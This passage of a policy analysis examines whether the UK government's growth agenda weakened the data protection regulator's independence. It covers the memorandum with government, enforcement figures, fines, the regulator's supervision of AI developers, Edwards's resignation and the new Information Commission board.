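The ICO's reply of 29 May 2026 gave more space to the public than Edwards's letter had. One of its two aims for the year was that people should understand how AI systems use their data and have some control over it. The other was to be clear about what the law requires of organisations that deploy AI, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Its plans for the following year were:

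- the statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it had now offered ministers for the third time
- work with the public and technology companies on AI services that adapt themselves to each user
- a "how to" guide for the public, which Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* compared to the Green Cross Code, the road safety rules that British children learn
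- resources for organisations that buy ready-made AI tools and need to check them first
- guidance on how AI agents can comply with the UK GDPR

The ICO could do most of these things without new legislation, and the code, which did need it, already had its regulations. That makes them more achievable than the January 2025 promises, but less ambitious. Work on agents had begun by the autumn. The Information Commission, which had by then replaced the ICO, called for evidence with a deadline of 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). It announced the call on 8 October, alongside changes by ten AI developers to how they handle personal data, which *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) also covers.

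The government meanwhile tried to give regulators more specific instructions. In October 2025 the Chancellor announced that the 16 "key regulators" in the Regulatory Action Plan would receive clear direction on supporting growth. Departments then drew up measurable goals for regulators that did not already have equivalent ones. The government's *Growth Goals 26/27*, for example, sets the medicines regulator a goal of deciding 95% of national medicines licensing applications within 210 days.

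The ICO's entry is a single paragraph and contains no goals. The government said this was because the ICO was about to become the Information Commission, which would set out its contribution to growth in a new strategy. The two would agree goals "in due course". This was a sensible reason to wait, but it left the ICO without growth goals from the government while ministers were demanding measurable results from regulators. The ICO's draft strategy for 2026 to 2028, open for consultation until 23 August, prioritised children's data, AI, public sector data use and cyber resilience, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO issues draft corporate strategy for consultation*.

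### After Starmer

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ICO's sponsor department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI taskforce would report to the centre of government. Science and innovation went to the business department, and digital government went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

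The Cabinet Office did not mention the ICO. But on 30 September the culture department, DCMS, announced the changeover in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), which indicates that sponsorship of the regulator had moved to DCMS.

This made the unfinished promises harder to coordinate. For example, a decision to exempt AI companies from data protection rules would now concern the culture department as the regulator's sponsor, the Cabinet Office for its AI strategy, and the business department for its work on regulation. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new Prime Minister might have divided AI policy so widely that nobody could take charge of it. One consultant who worked closely with the government told Ball that nothing would get done before September or October.

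Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, which Ball contrasted with Starmer's focus on growth. But the demands on regulators continued. Burnham's government did not repeal the growth duty, and the Cabinet Office described AI as a source of "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Eight days after the reorganisation, the ICO still described the Regulating for Growth Bill as something the government was working on. The new Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had signed the original letter to regulators in December 2024.

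## Did the growth push weaken the regulator's independence?

Critics of the ICO claim that ministers gained legal control over it, that political pressure changed its choices, and that it enforced the law less as a result. These are separate claims, and the one about political pressure is the strongest. The 2025 Act gave ministers some influence but no power to decide cases, and most of the weak enforcement that critics have documented happened before Edwards wrote to ministers in January 2025.

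### Legal control

In February 2025 Open Rights Group sent MPs evidence on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It objected that ministers would appoint the Information Commission's non-executive members at their own discretion, and that the Commission would have to consult ministers before laying a code of practice before Parliament.

Appointments matter because the board now makes decisions that the Commissioner used to make alone. Ministers cannot order the regulator to drop a case, but they can choose people who are unlikely to bring it. They already chose the Commissioner, so the Act extended an existing power to more posts. Open Rights Group wanted a select committee to take over the appointments and responsibility for the budget. It pointed out that parliamentary committees had made similar recommendations in 2003, 2006 and 2014, as had a commission that Gordon Brown led for Labour. Labour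 did not adopt the idea in government.

The duty to consult gives ministers less power. They could argue for an AI code that gives developers more freedom, but the Commission could still publish a stricter one. It might be reluctant to disagree with ministers, though, because it also needs them to legislate on experiments and advertising.

The previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when the 2024 election was called, would have let ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator. Its first version would also have required ministers' approval for statutory codes. Labour's Bill included neither power. But the "strategic steers" that Labour has since proposed for regulators in general could give ministers something close to the power to set priorities.

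The European Union takes an interest in the ICO's independence because personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British data protection adequate. According to Open Rights Group, members of the European Parliament and its civil liberties committee raised concerns about the ICO's independence in 2023, and the Commission shared them. The Parliament also criticised the ICO's "very low rates of hard enforcement" in a report on the trade agreement with Britain. Most of this criticism concerned the Conservative Bill, although Open Rights Group argued that the problem with independence remained in Labour's. The Commission nevertheless renewed its adequacy decisions in December 2025, six months after the Act became law, allowing data to keep flowing freely.

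### The memorandum of understanding

On 8 January 2026, Edwards and two ministers signed the *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) between the Information Commissioner's Office and HM Government* (2026). It is not legally enforceable. In it, both sides recognise the ICO's independence and agree that nothing in the memorandum prevents the ICO from taking action against a government department.

The government made most of the specific commitments. It promised to publish an annual statement on how it keeps people's data safe, to keep a named official responsible for data protection risk, and to ask for the ICO's advice early when a project carries significant risk. The ICO said in a statement issued the same day, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner’s Office and His Majesty’s Government*, that the agreement followed several serious data breaches, some of which had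 put lives at risk, and that the government needed to "do more and move faster".

Critics were more worried about the ICO's closeness to government. Writing for Open Rights Group, Mariano delli Santi (2026) objected in *The ICO isn't doing its job* to ministers describing the new relationship as one of "partnership rather than opposition". Privacy Laws & Business asked in the headline of *More ICO/Government cooperation* whether the ICO would now focus less on rights.

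Parts of the memorandum support them. The two sides agreed to take a "no surprises approach", with a free flow of information about their work. The memorandum leaves unclear what this would require if, for example, a whistleblower told the ICO that a department was unlawfully running benefit claims through an AI system. It might mean only that the department should have told the ICO about the system before launching it. It might also mean that the ICO should warn the department before opening an investigation, which would give officials time to prepare.

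Ministers also said they were committed to the ICO's "public sector approach", under which it rarely fines public bodies. This conceded little, because government departments are among the bodies that benefit. The Commissioner also agreed to attend two government boards every six months, where the ICO may advise on projects it later has to investigate.

These concerns about independence are reasonable, but they have little to do with the growth push. The memorandum mentions economic growth as one aim of digital government, and the rest is about how departments look after data.

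### Political pressure

The week after Edwards sent his letter, the government removed the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, over concerns about growth. Open Rights Group told MPs that the removal had focused concern about the independence of regulators generally. It came too late to influence the letter, but about eight weeks before Edwards met Rachel Reeves to agree the ICO's commitments. In that time, a statement on enforcement priorities for advertising became a promise of "relaxing enforcement".

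Edwards had more protection than the competition chair, because the Crown could remove an Information Commissioner only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Nobody appears to have produced evidence that ministers threatened him, or that he dropped a particular case to please them. But he would have known what had happened to the competition chair, whose regulator ministers considered unhelpful.

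Open Rights Group's delli Santi accused Edwards of having "capitulated" to Labour's demands that he direct the ICO's work towards removing barriers for business.

The group's own account of earlier events suggests that concerns about the regulator's independence predate Labour's growth push. When Boris Johnson's government advertised the post in 2021, it expected candidates to support its deregulatory agenda, and about 30 MPs and peers from several parties asked the government to restart the recruitment. After his appointment, Edwards supported the Conservative reform of data protection law, while several other watchdogs criticised it. When the election ended that Bill, he said he was disappointed and that the ICO would see which proposals it could still adopt "where legislative changes were not strictly required". He then welcomed Labour's version of the Bill.

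On this evidence, Edwards would probably have offered ministers much of what they wanted anyway, so capitulation seems the wrong word for what he did. Some of his promises also covered work already under way. Open Rights Group could fairly answer that choosing a sympathetic regulator is a form of political influence too, but a Conservative government chose Edwards more than three years before the growth letter. The group conceded in its evidence that "correlation does not prove causation".

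The government's pressure had some effect, in that ministers set the subject and the deadline, the Treasury chose which promises to publish, and the ICO then reported to the Prime Minister on how it was helping business. It is harder to show that the pressure altered a decision about a particular company.

### "From Meta to Microsoft"

Critics objected particularly to one sentence in the ICO's January 2025 letter to ministers. In it, Edwards said technology firms "from Meta to Microsoft" were launching products in the UK before the EU, and credited the "more predictable and pragmatic regulatory environment we offer".

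Open Rights Group read this as a boast about leaving British users unprotected. Under pressure from European regulators, Meta had suspended plans to train AI on its users' data, and X had promised to stop using Europeans' personal data for its model. The group and several members of the public had complained to the ICO about Meta's plans, but the ICO closed the complaints without, in the group's view, any meaningful investigation.

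In *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), the ICO gave a different account of its dealings with these companies, saying its engagement had led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change their generative AI products. It said the changes improved transparency and security, and stopped some use of data until the organisations could meet their legal obligations. It estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and would benefit.

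A company may launch early in Britain because the regulator answers its questions quickly, or because the regulator demands less. Edwards's sentence fits either explanation. It was still an awkward boast for a regulator to make to ministers, because he presented the launches as a success without mentioning what protections users got. He would have done better to cite a product that the ICO had made both faster to launch and safer.

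Edwards's general defence was that protecting data and promoting growth go together. The same letter said that growth in the data economy depends on "strong information rights" and public trust. When the ICO published the letter, it called data protection an essential building block for growth. According to the ICO, Edwards said after meeting Reeves in March 2025 that using personal data could encourage growth "as long as the public can trust it will be appropriately protected".

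Open Rights Group agrees with Edwards that public trust supports growth. In its evidence, the group argued that enforcement maintains public trust in new technology and protects businesses that obey the law from competitors that don't. It disagrees with him about whether the ICO's record deserves trust. If Edwards was right about the link between trust and growth, failing to act on serious breaches harms growth as well as the people affected.

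### Enforcement before and after the letter

The critics' figures are striking, but they cover different periods and count different things. These are the main ones in Open Rights Group's evidence of February 2025:

| Period | What it counts | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–22 | Fines under the UK GDPR | 4, totalling £633,000 |
| 2021–22 | Enforcement notices under the UK GDPR | 0 |
| 2023–24 | Fines and enforcement notices against public bodies | 1 fine, 2 notices |
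| 2023–24 | Reprimands to public bodies | 28 |
| 2023–24 | UK GDPR enforcement actions against private organisations | 8 |
| 2024 | Data protection complaints that led to "regulatory action" | 1 of 25,582 |
| Year to February 2025 | UK GDPR fines and enforcement notices against companies | 0 |

The last figure comes from David Erdos, a data protection scholar at the University of Cambridge, who used the ICO's published information. It leaves out penalties under PECR. One case in more than 25,000 is very few, even allowing for the limits of the complaints figure. That figure depends on what the ICO classed as regulatory action, and does not show how many complaints were justified or ended with advice to the organisation.

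Almost all of this happened before the growth letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The ICO's reliance on reprimands in the public sector also predates the letter. Edwards introduced that policy soon after taking office in January 2022 because he believed engaging with senior officials would prevent more harm than fines. The Home Office received three reprimands in 2022, including one for answering more than 22,000 requests for personal data late, and another in 2024. Open Rights Group reasonably cites this as evidence that reprimands do not deter.

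The most serious criticism of the ICO concerns its response to a Ministry of Defence data breach. In 2022 an official there leaked a spreadsheet with details of about 19,000 people trying to escape the Taliban, which Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* calls the worst data breach in British history. Delli Santi cites reports linking the leak to at least 49 deaths. The ICO decided not to open a formal investigation. It said in 2025 that it could add little to the work the ministry had already done, and that an investigation would take staff away from other priorities.

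That decision led to a parliamentary inquiry and to a letter from more than 70 civil liberties groups, academics and lawyers in November 2025. The signatories blamed a lack of enforcement, particularly against public bodies, for an 11% rise in reported breaches (Dissent, 2025, *UK privacy regulator has seen 'collapse in enforcement activity,' rights coalition says*). The rise is weak evidence that a lack of enforcement was the cause, because reports also rise when attacks become more common or organisations get better at noticing them. The Afghan case does raise doubts about whether the ICO was willing to confront the government. But the growth push was meant to help business, so it does not explain leniency towards the Ministry of Defence.

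The ICO's fines rose from a low level after January 2025, which suggests that growth policy did not make it reluctant to punish companies. In 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, about 22 times its total fines for 2021–22, as well as the software supplier Advanced £3.07 million and the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million. All three fines followed security failures that exposed personal data. In February 2026 it fined Reddit more than £14 million over its use of children's data.

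These fines do not show that the ICO became generally tougher. A few large cases can dominate the totals, and the three security cases involved attacks that predated the letter. None of them concerned the kind of new product that ministers wanted to encourage. Any effect of the growth push is more likely to show in how the regulator treats AI companies.

### Ten AI developers

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. It chose 11 developers according to their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, Stan reported. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission announced that ten of them had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. The ten were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek,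 Cohere and Stability AI.

Between them, the developers agreed to explain their use of data more clearly, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more strictly. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the regulator expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The regulator said it was monitoring their progress.

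This is a real result that covers most of the best-known AI companies. Its value depends on how many of the changes are still promises, which the phrase "made, or committed to make" leaves unclear. The regulator also said that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and that it was raising the problem with the government. A stricter regulator might have issued enforcement notices, though one argument for patience is that a notice to one company would not fix an industry-wide problem.

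It is difficult to say how much the growth push influenced that choice. The regulator had been scrutinising these companies for two years, since before ministers wrote to it, and had preferred engagement for even longer.

Elon Musk's xAI was the eleventh company. The regulator paused its supervision of xAI because it had opened a formal investigation into xAI and the company behind X, which it announced in February (ICO, 2026). It is examining their legal basis for using personal data in the Grok AI system, and the system's design and safeguards, after concerns that Grok could generate harmful sexualised images and video. The investigation was still open in October. So the growth commitments did not stop the ICO from formally investigating a prominent AI developer, at least where the potential harm was obvious.

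### A new board and an outside review

Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026 after an investigation into his workplace conduct, not over growth policy. He had stepped back in February. He accepted that he had shown poor judgement and made inappropriate attempts at humour that caused offence (Markson, 2026, *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*). According to the ICO, its chief executive, Paul Arnold, took over the Commissioner's reserved powers on 10 June, when the investigation found a case to answer.

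Arnold became interim chief executive of the Information Commission on 30 September and sits on its board with seven non-executive members, who share responsibility for its decisions. That should make the regulator harder to influence through one person, provided the members are willing to disagree with the ministers who appointed them. One of the seven, Scott McPherson, was a director general in four government departments, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026). His experience could help the Commission deal with Whitehall, and his presence alone does not make the board subservient.

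The board had no chair at the launch, when DCMS was still recruiting one. In late November, DCMS described the board as seven non-executives and an interim chief executive. Ministers' choice of chair will probably show more about what they want from the regulator than the other appointments do.

Open Rights Group wants Parliament to appoint the head of the regulator, and has started a petition to "reset" it. The petition also calls for a right to appeal to a tribunal when the regulator closes a complaint, and a five-year ban on its senior leaders taking jobs in the industries they regulated. Brian Plastow, the serving Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, has signed it. In *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*, he hoped that the new Commission and its chair would enforce the law more actively and reassert their independence from the Home Office. His main concern was state surveillance,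 which again has little to do with the Treasury's growth policy.

On 26 November 2026 the government launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan KC. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) describes it as a way to learn from Edwards's departure. Monaghan will look at how staff raise concerns and how leaders respond, and will invite current and former staff to contribute.

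The review also covers the Commission's relationship with DCMS, its sponsor department. In July the ICO said it would commission the review jointly with its then sponsor (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy watchdog says review will be commissioned with tech ministry*). DCMS has since taken over, and consulted the Commission's board on the terms of reference. DCMS has therefore launched a review of its own relationship with a regulator that is supposed to hold it to account. Monaghan could ask whether ministers' demands have affected regulatory decisions, but the review is mainly about the workplace. DCMS expects the report in the first quarter of 2027 and has promised to publish the findings.
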